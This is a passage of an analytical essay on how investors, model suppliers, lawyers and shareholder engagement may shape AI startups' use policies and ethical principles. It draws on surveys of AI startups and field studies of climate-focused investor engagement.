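Due diligence is the most likely point for an investor to read a startup's use policy. The Paladin code is useful here because its commitments mainly reflect the issues that signatories will examine before investing. Several of them concern harmful uses or unacceptable customers. Signatories have to look at whether a company:

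- sells only to countries that abide by international law, as the United States sees it
- obeys sanctions and keeps sensitive technology from prohibited buyers
- tests its AI models thoroughly and tries to protect against misuse and harm to society
- looks for dangerous abilities that emerge in its systems and reduces the risk
- prevents discrimination through its technology
- considers human alternatives to full automation.

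None of the 14 commitments mentions an acceptable use policy or a specific use that customers must avoid, such as fraud or sexual images of real people. A startup could satisfy an investor's concerns about misuse by describing its filters. The demands about buyers are more specific but largely repeat what American law requires of American companies.

Radical Ventures, a Canadian firm that invests only in AI, published a tool based on the one it uses itself. *Underwriting Responsible AI*, by Morris and Rosenberg, describes it as a risk register that covers social and ethical impact, regulatory compliance, and technical risk. The investor scores each threat by its likelihood and the damage it would do. A common method is to rate both from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings. Sexual deepfakes might score 4 × 5 = 20 for an image generator and 1 × 5 = 5 for a tool that draws floor plans. The register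 also includes suggested ways to reduce the risk, and the investor can make sure the startup has enough money to carry them out.

This method would tend to produce different policies at different startups, because the image generator needs a ban that the floor plan tool hardly needs. According to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*, Radical was not suggesting that other funds avoid particular applications or trying to set a level of acceptable risk for the whole sector.

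Reframe Venture and its partners released another tool in December 2025, with questions that vary by industry and by the startup's stage. Reframe says the tool is meant to help investors decide what to ask and is "not a form to send directly to founders." Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) gives much weight to whether a startup depends too heavily on one model or supplier. An investor who follows that advice has a commercial reason to read the supplier's use policy, since the supplier could forbid the startup's main product.

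Many investors start with more basic worries. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, opens with a fifteen-minute call in which the investor asks whether the company can give a live demonstration with inputs the investor chooses, what its gross margin on AI is, and who its three biggest business customers are and what they use the product for every day. The last question could reveal a harmful use, but its purpose is to find out whether anyone really uses the product. The framework then covers whether the AI is real or people secretly do the work.

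Contract terms would give investors more power over policies than due diligence questions do. Business Law Today's *Draft Model Clauses for Responsible Investing* offers clauses that add human rights and environmental duties to investment contracts, along with codes of conduct for the company and the investor. If venture firms adopted these clauses widely, they could make startups' policies more similar. So far, the standard NVCA documents contain no such clauses for AI.

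### Restrictions from suppliers

A startup that wants to use a supplier's model has to accept the supplier's terms, whether or not it believes responsible AI is good business, and the supplier can end its access for breaking them. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Google's cloud also made the startup partly responsible for its own users' compliance.

DataRobot, an American company whose software helps businesses build and run AI systems, refers customers to such restrictions through its *AI Policy*. The policy lists documents from the companies whose models DataRobot offers, including Anthropic's use policy. A customer who follows the link will find, for example, Anthropic's own wording of the ban on tracking people without their consent. For Amazon's Nova models, DataRobot links to the use policy of Amazon's cloud business instead.

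A link does not by itself oblige DataRobot's customers to obey Anthropic's policy; DataRobot would have to include the policy in its contracts with them. The example shows that a company's published documents can refer to a supplier's rules, but not how strictly anyone applies those rules to customers.

DataRobot's page also shows the influence of regulation. It oddly puts Anthropic's use policy under a heading for the supplier's copyright policy, near headings for technical documentation and a summary of training data. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to produce all three, so DataRobot probably arranged the page with that law in mind. Two companies with no investor or supplier in common might publish very similar pages for the same reason.

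Startups that use several suppliers may end up with stricter rules. Suppose one supplier prohibits 40 uses and another prohibits 30, with 20 on both lists. A startup that offers both suppliers' models under a single policy has to prohibit all 50 uses. It could instead apply each supplier's rules only to that supplier's model, which would keep more customers but make the policy harder to follow. Either way, the startup can add its own bans.

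A startup that uses one company's model through another company's cloud may have to follow both companies' policies. Surveys have found that AI startups that partner with large technology companies are more likely to have AI principles. This correlation is consistent with influence from suppliers but could have other causes.

Law firms can spread rules too. Lowenstein Sandler told readers about the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments and advised businesses adopting AI to have a qualified lawyer help tailor their policies. It expected investors who had signed the commitments to look for detailed testing and for evidence that someone at the startup oversaw AI. A startup might therefore adopt some of the commitments on its lawyer's advice, without any investor asking it to.

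Startups can also copy their competitors' use policies, which are public. A founder with no lawyer can adapt one in an hour. Such copying would make policies similar across the whole industry, whereas investors' influence should make them similar mainly within each investor's portfolio.

### Telling investors' influence from suppliers'

To separate these causes, a researcher could collect the policies of a few hundred startups that build on other companies' models, take them two at a time, and measure what share of their prohibitions each pair has in common. Klyman's comparison cannot answer this question because it covers only companies that make their own models. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

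| | Same lead investor | Different lead investors |
|---|---|---|
| Same model supplier | 64% | 62% |
| Different model suppliers | 42% | 40% |

Here, sharing a supplier raises the overlap by 22 percentage points, and sharing an investor raises it by 2. If investors were the main cause, the gap between the columns would be large and the gap between the rows small. The researcher would also have to compare startups in the same industry, because companies backed by a venture firm that specialises in health care will have similar rules on medical advice, whatever the firm tells them.

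Investors sometimes influence which supplier a startup uses, for example by arranging a discount on computing power. The investor then indirectly causes the startup to adopt the supplier's rules, but the table would attribute the whole effect to the supplier. Influence is even harder to attribute when a strategic investor is also the supplier. If Amazon owns shares in a startup and sells it computing power, a researcher may be unable to tell whether the startup accepted Amazon's rules to satisfy a shareholder or because the supply contract required it.

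A malware ban shared by two startups is almost no evidence of an investor's influence, since their suppliers and the law probably require it. A shared ban would be much better evidence if no supplier or law required it, it were rare elsewhere, and it appeared in the same unusual wording at six companies with a common investor. The evidence would be stronger still if those companies used different law firms.

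The timing of policy changes could provide the strongest test. If startups that build on Claude change their rules to match Anthropic's November 2026 policy over the next few months, and startups that use other models do not, the supplier is the likely cause. To test the influence of investors, a researcher could study companies that were already funded by the firms that signed the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments in November 2023, since their founders could not have chosen or avoided an investor because of its signature. If these companies' policies changed more over the following year than those of similar startups whose investors never signed, the code probably had some effect.

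## What surveys of AI startups show

Nobody appears to have run tests like these on startups' use policies. The closest evidence is two surveys that asked AI startups whether they had ethical principles and compared the answers with funding records. Neither survey asked about rules for customers, so at most they show how funding correlates with a startup's stated ethics.

### The 2021 survey

For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed founders and other senior staff at AI startups between January and March 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. They contacted 3,790 startups and received 225 responses (6%). The startups were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, and almost 80% of the responses came from the United States, Canada and Europe.

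The main results cover 160 of these startups. Of those, 93 (58%) had a set of ethical AI principles, and 37 had turned down business because of them. That is 23% of all 160 startups and 40% of those with principles. Thirty-three had stopped using some training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee.

An earlier summary of the survey in *Ethics and AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2021) gives very different figures. In that summary, 9% of the startups with principles had turned down business and 30% had dismissed someone. The later counts are more believable, because it would be strange for small companies to fire people over their principles three times as often as they refused a customer.

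The low response rate matters more than this discrepancy. A founder who has written a set of principles is probably more willing to answer questions about ethics than one who hasn't. If startups with principles were twice as likely to respond, the true share would be about 41%, not 58%. Bessen and colleagues corrected for differences in response by age and location, but could not correct for interest in ethics.

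Another study looked for published principles and found far fewer. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, checked more than 8,700 firms and found 125 sets of AI principles, enough for about 1.4% of the firms. Their sample was not limited to startups, which could explain some of the gap. Many of the startups surveyed may also have had principles that they never published, or that existed only as a general understanding among the founders.

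### Principles and use policies

AI principles usually concern how a company builds its own products, such as whether it checks its training data for bias, while a use policy binds customers. A startup that sells hiring software could promise to test it for racial bias and still let employers use the scores however they liked. Another could forbid many uses without having any AI principles. Unpublished principles can't bind customers unless the startup puts them in a contract.

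The survey did not define ethical AI principles, so each respondent decided what counted. The question about turning down business comes closest to measuring a restriction on use, because a startup that refuses a customer has decided who may have its product. But Bessen and colleagues did not ask who the customers were or how much money was at stake, so a startup that gave up a large police contract would have given the same answer as one that declined a small job from an unpleasant client.

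### Funding, partners and privacy law

Bessen and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much more or less likely startups with a given characteristic were to have principles. They controlled for whether a startup had fewer than 11 employees and whether it was in a city with many venture firms. The outcome is yes or no, so a coefficient of 0.23 means a difference of 23 percentage points. Each row of the table comes from a separate regression, and the last column gives approximate 95% ranges based on the standard errors.

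| Characteristic | Difference in the chance of having principles (points) | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Any funding by the end of 2019 | −6 | −22 to +11 |
| Series A or later funding | −25 | −44 to −7 |
| Shares data with a technology firm | +23 | +7 to +39 |
| Experience with EU privacy law | +24 | +8 to +40 |

The regressions include two further adjustments. One allows for lower response rates among some startups, such as Californian ones. The other weights startups so that those with and without principles are similar in age, size and whether they are American. This is an odd choice because the aim was to compare startups with and without funding, and matching them by whether they had principles does little to make those two groups alike. However, this second adjustment hardly changed the results.

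The Series A figure offers only weak support for the argument that venture capital weakens restrictions, because just 18 startups, about 11% of the sample, had Series A funding. (The paper's text gives 24%, which is the table's figure for seed funding.) Among 18 startups, a difference of 25 points amounts to four or five companies.

The startups may also have differed before they raised the money. Those without principles were more likely to call data the most important resource in their market, and 78% of them used neural networks, which often need a lot of data. Such a startup has reason to raise a lot of money and to avoid promises about which data it will use. It could therefore have Series A funding and no principles even if no investor had objected to its adopting them.

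The survey also doesn't really compare venture-backed startups with the rest. Its largest source of names was Crunchbase, a database of startups, from which Bessen and colleagues chose companies that had already received some funding. Many startups that count as having no early funding had probably raised money in 2020.

The results on turning down business fit the weakening argument less well. Startups with funding by the end of 2019 were about 12 percentage points more likely to have refused a customer on principle. The estimate is barely distinguishable from zero, and a funded startup can better afford to lose a sale. Still, a researcher who expected investors to prevent costly refusals would have predicted that funded startups refused customers less often.

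Startups that shared data with a technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business because of their principles. The survey's averages imply that roughly 36% of these startups had done so, compared with 13% of the others. Part of this gap exists because startups with such partners were more likely to have principles, and only startups with principles could turn down business because of them.

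The partner may have asked for the principles, much as model suppliers impose their own rules, or it may have preferred startups that already had them. The partner was usually not Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In the follow-up survey, 48% of startups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15% shared it with any of those three.

A startup counted as having experience with EU privacy law if it had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This result has more support from other research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of AI practitioners in companies. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible AI and often traced this awareness to EU rules. In the United States and Britain, many had first heard of it through their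 employer's policies or public debate. Local culture and demographics also made a difference. The review does not list investors as a factor.

Employees may matter too. Ahmed and Jia argue that companies adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and tend to favour companies that have them. Each one-unit rise in a firm's job postings for AI researchers was associated with 22% higher odds of having principles. For an average firm in their data, that would raise the chance from about 1.4% to 1.7%. AI patents had no such association, which suggests that working with AI is not enough by itself to lead a firm to adopt principles. A startup that raises money to hire scientists might therefore adopt principles soon afterwards to attract them.

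### Why the abstract points the other way

In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Bessen and colleagues say startups with non-seed funding from institutional investors were more likely to establish principles, but the regression in the table above shows the reverse. The abstract's claim appears to rest on another regression, which includes early funding (by the end of 2019), Series A or later funding, and an interaction between the two.

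The interaction coefficient, +0.366, measures how far the result for startups with both kinds of funding differs from the sum of the two separate effects. The total difference between these startups and those with neither kind is the sum of all three coefficients.

| Funding | Calculation | Difference from startups with neither (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early funding only | −0.470 | −47 |
| Series A or later only | −0.062 | −6 |
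| Both | −0.470 − 0.062 + 0.366 = −0.166 | −17 |

Startups with both kinds of funding were therefore about 17 points less likely to have principles than startups with neither, but about 30 points more likely than startups with early funding only. The abstract's claim is true of the second comparison, but a reader would naturally take it to mean the first.

Even the 30-point figure is doubtful, because the labels on the first two coefficients are probably swapped. If the table is right as printed, startups with early funding should trail the others by at least 10 points on average, but the gap is about 6 points in the simpler regression. Switching the labels removes this conflict. Startups with both kinds of funding would then be 30 points above those with Series A funding only, and about 10 points below those with early funding only. The 17-point gap would not change, because it is the sum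 of the same three numbers.

Bessen and colleagues also seem to have doubted their finding on institutional funding. In the 2021 summary, they reported that prior funding did not appear to be related to principles. The abstract of *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), the version published in conference proceedings in July 2022, keeps the findings on technology partners and privacy law but omits the one on institutional funding. The survey gives no good reason to think that venture funding made startups more likely to adopt principles. It contains some evidence that funded startups had them less often, but too few companies had later funding for that evidence to carry much weight.

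### The follow-up survey

*The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), the follow-up, examined the reverse relationship, whether ethical startups raise more money. Of the 4,593 startups contacted, 376 (8%) responded. The share with principles was 59%, almost the same as in the earlier survey.

Having a policy did not predict more funding, but costly actions did, such as dropping training data, hiring programmers from minorities and turning down business. According to a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the research paper counted how many of several such actions each startup had taken. It found little correlation with funding for startups that had taken only one action, but a significant correlation for those that had taken three or more. The relationship also seemed stronger among startups with more complex AI systems, such as neural networks.

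About 40% of the startups with a policy had never given anything up to follow it. Some may have ignored it, but others may never have faced a conflict. A startup that makes invoice-checking software could go years without meeting a customer it had to refuse.

Most of these actions have little to do with use policies. Hiring a more diverse team, for example, doesn't stop a customer from misusing the product. Turning down business is the closest to a use restriction, and Impink lists it among the actions related to funding. If that result is sound, it counts against the argument that venture capital weakens use policies, because investors apparently gave more money to companies that had refused revenue.

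### Principles as a signal to investors

The researchers' explanation is that a startup's actions signal to investors how careful it is. Investors can't easily tell a careful startup from a careless one, so they look for actions a careless one would not take. A signal is informative only if a careless startup would lose more than it gained by sending it.

Suppose founders gain $300,000 if investors believe they are careful. Publishing a set of principles costs $5,000, so careful and careless founders both publish one, and investors can't use it to tell them apart. Now suppose each startup has some training data of doubtful origin. Dropping it costs the careful startup $100,000, because it has other data, and the careless startup $500,000, because its product depends on it. Only the careful startup will drop the data, so an investor who hears that a startup has done so can infer that it is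 careful.

Gilbert + Tobin quotes the researchers as writing that startups "could copy stock language" from other firms for their ethical AI policies, or choose not to enforce the policies. Ahmed and Jia found that published principles were very similar to one another. In HEC Paris' *Rethinking AI Ethics Beyond Compliance* (2025), Impink warns that startups' policies may lack oversight boards or audits. A 2025 study by E.Y. Chan, as described by Toronto Metropolitan University, found that specific, believable claims about social responsibility could help startups but vague ones might hurt them.

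The argument applies equally to acceptable use policies, which are public and easy to copy. An investor would learn more from how many accounts a startup has suspended, or from a contract it has refused, than from its list of prohibited uses.

Investors can only respond to signals they can see, however. They can look up a startup's programmers on LinkedIn but probably won't know that it deleted a dataset unless the founder mentions it. If signalling were the whole explanation, visible actions should be more closely related to funding than hidden ones. Dropping data, which is mostly hidden, was also related to funding, which suggests that signalling was not the only factor.

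Funding may lead startups to take these actions, rather than the reverse. A startup that has just raised $20 million can pay for expert advice, buy better data and turn down a doubtful customer, while one with three months of cash left may have to take the sale. In the 2021 questionnaire, startups reported whether they had taken each action but not when. If the follow-up did the same, some startups may have acted only after they were funded.

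Company size could produce some of the correlation. If one programmer in four is a woman or belongs to a minority, and every startup hires without regard to either, a startup with 4 programmers has a 68% chance of having hired at least one such person, and a startup with 12 has a 97% chance. Funding pays for hiring, so better-funded startups would look more ethical on this measure even if they behaved no differently. Good management is another possible cause, since a capable founder may be better at both raising money and handling data.

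### What founders said about investors

Winecoff and Watkins give a less flattering account of what investors reward. The companies in their interviews had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond a Series B round. Founders described investors and clients who often lacked the knowledge to judge an AI product or had no interest in the technical details. Two founders who presented the scientific merits of their technology said investors had dismissed it as "science projects" or "high school projects".

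One founder had included more varied data so that the company's model would work on a wider range of people. This lowered the model's accuracy scores and made the company look worse than competitors that had tested on easier data. In the follow-up survey, however, startups that combined diverse data with other actions tended to receive more funding. One founder's experience is weaker evidence than a survey of hundreds, but it shows how investors can unintentionally discourage responsible practice by backing whichever company reports the higher accuracy.

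Many founders responded by keeping their inflated public message separate from their internal practice. Several considered "AI" a buzzword with no precise meaning. One founder thought investors' fear of missing the next big company kept the hype going. Founders said that inside their companies they selected data carefully, ran suitable tests and sometimes had academics check their work independently.

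These founders believed that their conduct was better than their marketing. People who worry about empty ethics statements usually imagine the reverse, a company whose public promises are better than its conduct. The founders may have been flattering themselves, since Winecoff and Watkins had only their word for it. But if they were right, a published use policy might make a startup look either better or worse than it is, and a startup with a two-line policy could be turning away bad customers every month.

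Founders who were hesitant about venture capital objected to its timetable as much as its values. One had worked at a startup that needed to grow slowly, but its investors wanted publicity, which would raise the price of the next round and impress their own limited partners. The same founder compared venture capital to rocket fuel, which suits very few businesses. Another worried that investors accustomed to ordinary software would set deadlines too short for sound AI development.

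Some founders select their investors by avoiding venture capital, but not all can do so. One founder admitted that being able to decline money was a luxury. Winecoff and Watkins point out that women and Black and Latino founders raise less money than others and so have fewer investors to choose from. A founder with strong ethical views may therefore have less freedom to act on them than other founders do.

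The interviews are good evidence that some founders felt this pressure, but Winecoff and Watkins did not interview any investors. The pressure concerned claims, accuracy figures and deadlines, and none of the founders described an investor asking them to change the rules for customers.

### Experiments and newer data

Controlled experiments could separate cause from correlation, but Deng and colleagues found only two among their 161 studies. In a more recent experiment on startups in general, *ESG Aversion*, Zhang and Zou (2025) asked 129 American venture investors to rate profiles of invented startups, some randomly labelled as having an environmental, social or governance (ESG) focus. The investors knew that their ratings would determine which real startups the researchers recommended to them, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

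The label reduced investors' interest by about 5.1%, roughly half as much as a founder's degree from a top university increased it. It also reduced interest by about 5.7% among the 409 founders who rated invented investors. Both groups expected partners with the label to be less profitable and harder to win over.

In a second stage, Zhang and Zou offered participants extra recommendations in return for part of a possible lottery prize, and assured them that the quality would be the same. Investors were more than twice as likely to pay when the extra list favoured ESG startups. They seem to have liked the cause but doubted it would make money. That doubt conflicts with what investors say in surveys. According to Project Liberty Institute, 83% of venture investors with more than five years' experience expected companies with stronger responsible AI practices to do better financially.

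The 5.1% figure may not apply to use policies, because the experiment tested ESG labels rather than AI principles and the effect was strongest for environmental labels. Adopting a label also takes little effort, whereas the follow-up survey found that funding correlated with actions that required sacrifice. Both findings could be right if investors mildly distrust ethical branding but value evidence that a startup is well run.

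A legal commitment to a public benefit does not seem to put investors off. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, studied every public benefit corporation registered in Delaware through 2024. Within three years of founding, 11.2% had raised venture capital, compared with 5.6% of ordinary startups. Among companies that raised venture capital and converted to this form, nearly 80% converted after their first venture investment, when investors could usually have vetoed the change.

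Much of this is selection, since funds with stated social aims were much more likely to invest in such companies. But Chen and Mezzanotti also found that when American states restricted their public pension funds from considering social goals, venture investment in local public benefit corporations fell, and so did the number of new ones. This is closer to influence, since some founders apparently chose a different legal form because funding for benefit corporations had become scarcer, without any investor having to ask. The same could happen with a ban on a particular kind of customer, although such a ban leaves directors much less discretion than they have in a benefit corporation when balancing profit against other goals.

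## What research on shareholder engagement implies

The surveys of AI startups could not show whether investors had changed a company's principles or had picked companies that already had them. Research on listed companies can better answer this question because investors have kept records of what they asked for and, in one case, researchers chose at random which companies would receive a request. Since most of this research concerns climate change and other environmental and social aims, it gives some idea of how much companies change when an investor asks for stricter conduct, but it is less useful for understanding the effect of investors who want looser rules.

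### Selling shares or asking for change

Shareholders who dislike a company's conduct can sell their shares, which economists call exit, or press the company to change, which they call voice. Engagement is the usual form of voice and includes letters, calls, meetings and votes.

Selling listed shares takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. It hurts the company only if enough shareholders sell to push the price down, which makes new capital more expensive. Several economists have therefore argued that pressing companies to change ("voice") does more than selling their shares ("exit") to reduce the harm they cause to outsiders. But a company has less reason to listen to an investor that can't sell, and some of the largest shareholders can't. BlackRock, an American asset manager with shares in thousands of companies, holds most of those shares through funds that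 copy an index, so it has little freedom to drop a company whose policies it dislikes.

### The letter to 300 companies

The best test of engagement is a field experiment by Heeb and Kölbel (2024), reported in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*. They worked with an index provider, a company that decides which shares an index contains and in what proportions. Funds that track the index buy those shares. Under this provider's published rule, companies without a science-based climate target would gradually lose their place in several of its climate indices.

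A science-based target is a plan to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, and a non-profit called the Science Based Targets initiative checks it. A company first sends the initiative a letter promising to set a target, then has 24 months to submit one. If it doesn't, the initiative's public register lists its promise as removed.

The indices covered 1,964 companies. Heeb and Kölbel left out those that had already committed to a target, along with 63 that a large investor campaign was already pressing, which left 1,227. The index provider could write to only 300, so the researchers chose that many at random, sampling within each country. In February 2022 the provider's chief executive wrote to the chair of each chosen company's board, explaining the exclusion rule and asking the company to commit to a target by the end of the year. The other 927 companies received no letter. Heeb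 and Kölbel had registered their plan in advance, and they took the results from the public register, not from the index provider.

| Status after one year | Received the letter (300) | No letter (927) |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised a target | 51 (17.0%) | 104 (11.2%) |
| Had a verified target | 12 (4.0%) | 42 (4.5%) |
| Either | 63 (21.0%) | 146 (15.7%) |

The letter raised the share of companies with a commitment by 5.3 percentage points, or about 16 extra companies. If the letter had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 28 tries. The approximate 95% range is from almost zero to about 10 points, so this is fairly good evidence that the letter had an effect but poor evidence of its size.

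The whole increase came from companies promising to set targets. Companies that received the letter were no more likely to have a verified target after a year, which is unsurprising since they had two years to submit one.

Kölbel and Heeb (2024) followed the companies for longer in *Index Provider Engagement and Climate Action*, a working paper they have since updated. Within two years, the share of companies that had committed to or set a target was 6.4 percentage points higher because of the letter. After four years, the letter had lowered reported emissions by about 18%. They detected no effect on the companies' value.

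The 18% fall in emissions is surprisingly large. If the extra 6.4% of companies had stopped emitting altogether and no others had changed, average emissions would have fallen by only 6.4%. So the letter must also have affected many companies whose target status it did not change, unless part of the 18% reflects chance or changes in how companies report emissions. Until someone explains the emissions result, it deserves less weight than the result on commitments.

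### A feasible request and a credible threat

Heeb and Kölbel point to three features of the letter that may have mattered. The request was easy to meet, at least at first, the chief executive wrote directly to the chair, and the exclusion rule gave the company a reason to act. Every letter had all three, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It measures the effect of drawing a company's attention to an existing threat, not the effect of the exclusion rule itself, because the 927 other companies faced the same rule and could have read it.

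The threat was credible mainly because the provider had fixed the rule in advance. Little money was definitely at stake. Funds that directly tracked the indices held somewhat more than $100 million, or about $50,000 per company on average. Institutions with several trillion dollars in assets had licensed the indices, but Heeb and Kölbel had no reliable figure for how much of that money followed the indices, and the companies presumably didn't either.

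An investor who asked an image-generation startup to ban sexual images of real people would be making a similar request. The ban is easy to write, and anyone can check whether the startup has published it. Turning away military customers would be much more expensive, and Heeb and Kölbel warn that their result may not hold for expensive reforms.

The gap between promises and verified targets also closely resembles the gap between publishing a ban and enforcing it. An experiment that counted published bans would record a success even if the startups never enforced them.

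### BlackRock's climate engagements

Derrien, Garel and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Risk Engagements*, studied nearly 7,000 of BlackRock's conversations with companies about climate risk between 2020 and 2024. To measure the results, they compared companies that BlackRock had engaged in 2020 or 2021 with companies it had not, over the two years before and after.

Engaged companies became 4.4 percentage points more likely to promise a science-based target, or 3.9 points when the researchers matched each one with a similar company. The relative size of this increase depends on the starting point. Derrien and colleagues now report that 1.5% of companies overall had made such a promise, but they gave 8% in a summary of an earlier version of the paper for ECGI, a European network of corporate governance researchers. A rise of 4.4 points would nearly quadruple the lower figure and increase the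 higher one by about half.

The findings on emissions have changed too. The earlier summary reported that engaged companies cut their emissions by 7.5% a year. In the July 2026 version, emissions fell relative to sales but not in total.

Engagement had its largest effect on disclosure. Among companies that had not been answering a widely used climate questionnaire, it raised the chance of answering by about 20 percentage points, or 16 in the matched comparison. Filling in a questionnaire is much easier than cutting emissions, so this fits the idea that companies mostly grant requests that take little effort.

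BlackRock favoured large emitters, which regulators, campaigners and other investors were also pressing. Derrien and colleagues dropped companies that some of these groups had targeted, and the results held. They also tested whether companies that BlackRock engaged only on social issues became more likely to promise a climate target, which should not happen if the climate conversations were the cause.

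That check is weaker than it looks because its estimate is imprecise. The social group's chance of promising a target rose by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but the approximate 95% range of −1 to +7 points easily includes the 4.4 points found for climate engagement. The kind of company BlackRock talks to could therefore still explain much of the rise.

BlackRock was mostly friendly to the companies it engaged. It voted for their directors more often than it otherwise would have, and it was less likely to support other shareholders' climate proposals at those companies. If a company did nothing, BlackRock tended to return the next year and to vote slightly less often for its directors. Derrien and colleagues found no sign that BlackRock sold shares.

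### Success rates without a control group

Older studies rely on investors' own records of which engagements succeeded. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) reported that 18% of one asset manager's engagements with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009 succeeded. The rate was 24% for requests about corporate governance and 13% for environmental and social ones. *Private Shareholder Engagements on Material ESG Issues* (Bauer, Derwall and Tissen, 2022) used later records from the same manager, covering 2,465 companies worldwide, and found that 19.9% of engagements succeeded.

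These rates overstate influence, as the climate letter shows. Without a control group, the index provider could have reported 63 successes from 300 letters, a rate of 21%. But at the control group's rate, about 47 of those 63 companies, or roughly three-quarters, would have made the commitment anyway. If the same proportion applied to the 19.9% found by Bauer and colleagues, the manager would have changed the outcome in about 5% of cases. The true proportion could be higher or lower, and we can't determine it from the records alone.

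Asset managers can also choose requests that are likely to succeed. A manager who learns from a company's executives that they plan to publish a new policy can ask for that policy and record a success when it appears. Heeb and Kölbel point out that managers have a reason to do this, since it makes their engagement look effective to clients.

Success rates also depend heavily on how success is defined. Dimson, Karakaş and Li (2026), in *Coordinated Engagements*, found a success rate of 52.7% in projects that Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a global network of investors, organised between 2007 and 2018. Many of these projects counted any rise in a company's score on the chosen topic as a success. In one project, on companies' climate lobbying, every engagement succeeded. Dimson and colleagues attribute this to worldwide support for limiting global warming, so the companies might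 well have changed without the investors.

Comparisons within the records are more useful, but the engagements being compared may have differed from the start. Bauer and colleagues found that engagements with a single contact succeeded 1.45% of the time, compared with 44.16% for those with several. Persistence may work, but investors also keep talking to companies that seem willing to change. The manager succeeded more often when it worked with other investors or interested groups (22%) than when it worked alone (14%), possibly because others joined the more promising cases.

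Dimson and colleagues have better evidence on whether a group of investors needs a leader. Without one, each investor may leave the work to the others. Projects with a designated lead investor had success rates 23% to 31% higher after adjusting for other differences. PRI decided which projects would have a leader, so the investors could not reserve leaders for easy cases. But PRI used leaders in no projects before 2010 and in almost every project from mid-2012, so part of the difference may come from companies' growing willingness to act on these subjects.

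Bauer and colleagues found that emissions fell relative to sales but total emissions did not change significantly, as in the latest BlackRock study. The equivalent for an AI startup would be a fall in misuse per user. If a company halved that rate while tripling its users, total misuse would still rise by 50%.

### The retreat from engagement

Investors have become less willing to ask companies to change. BlackRock, for example, engaged 930 companies on climate risk in 2020 and 1,435 in 2022, but only 871 in 2024. It also left two large investor groups on climate, Climate Action 100+ and the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative.

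Derrien and colleagues link the fall to a political backlash in the United States, where in 2022 Texas published a list of funds, including BlackRock's, that it accused of boycotting energy companies. BlackRock cut back mostly in industries where climate change matters less to profits. An asset manager's pressure on companies evidently depends on what its clients and their governments will accept.

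American shareholders are also filing fewer proposals, which are requests put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. The total fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, and no environmental proposal won a majority in either year, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Mishra (2026) reports in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* that environmental and social proposals fell sharply while governance proposals rose modestly.

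A change at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, probably contributed. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal off the ballot used to ask SEC staff whether they would object, but the staff largely stopped answering for the 2026 season. Some activists have since sued companies over excluded proposals, and *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* predicts substantial changes to the SEC's rules.

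### Engagement on AI

Investor engagement on AI also grew during the same period. The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on social and environmental goals, launched a coalition on ethical AI in September 2022. The coalition began with 29 financial institutions managing $6.3 trillion, according to Investment International. By November 2025 it had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap* (2025).

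The coalition asks technology companies to build human rights and ethics into how they develop, use and buy AI. According to Sustainable Investor, 52 of the 76 companies the coalition contacted responded, but large American cloud companies were notable among those that avoided dialogue. Those companies' use policies can also bind the startups that use their clouds.

PRI (2025) reports that among the companies the alliance assesses, the number with published AI principles rose from 33 in 2021 to 52 in September 2023 and 71 a year later. This increase correlates with the coalition's work, but there is no control group to show that the coalition caused it. ChatGPT was released two months after the coalition's launch and gave every technology company a reason to publish something about AI. The figures also count companies with AI principles, not companies with rules for customers.

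Shareholder proposals on AI have won little support. *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. These averages exaggerate any change in shareholders' views because the mix of proposals changed from year to year. Shareholders who voted on the same proposal twice voted nearly the same way both times.

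| Request | Company | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how AI and data centres affect climate goals | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | Alphabet | 12.4% | 12.3% |
| Report on risks from improper use of outside data in AI | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |

The totals understate support among other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, where founders control 52.9% and 60.8% of the votes through special shares. If the founders opposed the proposal on outside data and everyone voted, it won about 26% of the remaining votes at each company in 2026, still well short of a majority.

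Some proposals never reached a vote. In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude 12 shareholder proposals on various subjects, and four went to a vote anyway. In 2026, after the SEC's staff had stepped back from reviewing such exclusions, Amazon tried to exclude seven and succeeded each time.

The proposal closest to an acceptable use policy asked Alphabet only for an independent report on how it checks whether customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in harmful ways. It would not have barred any customer. It received 4.5% of the votes, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*.

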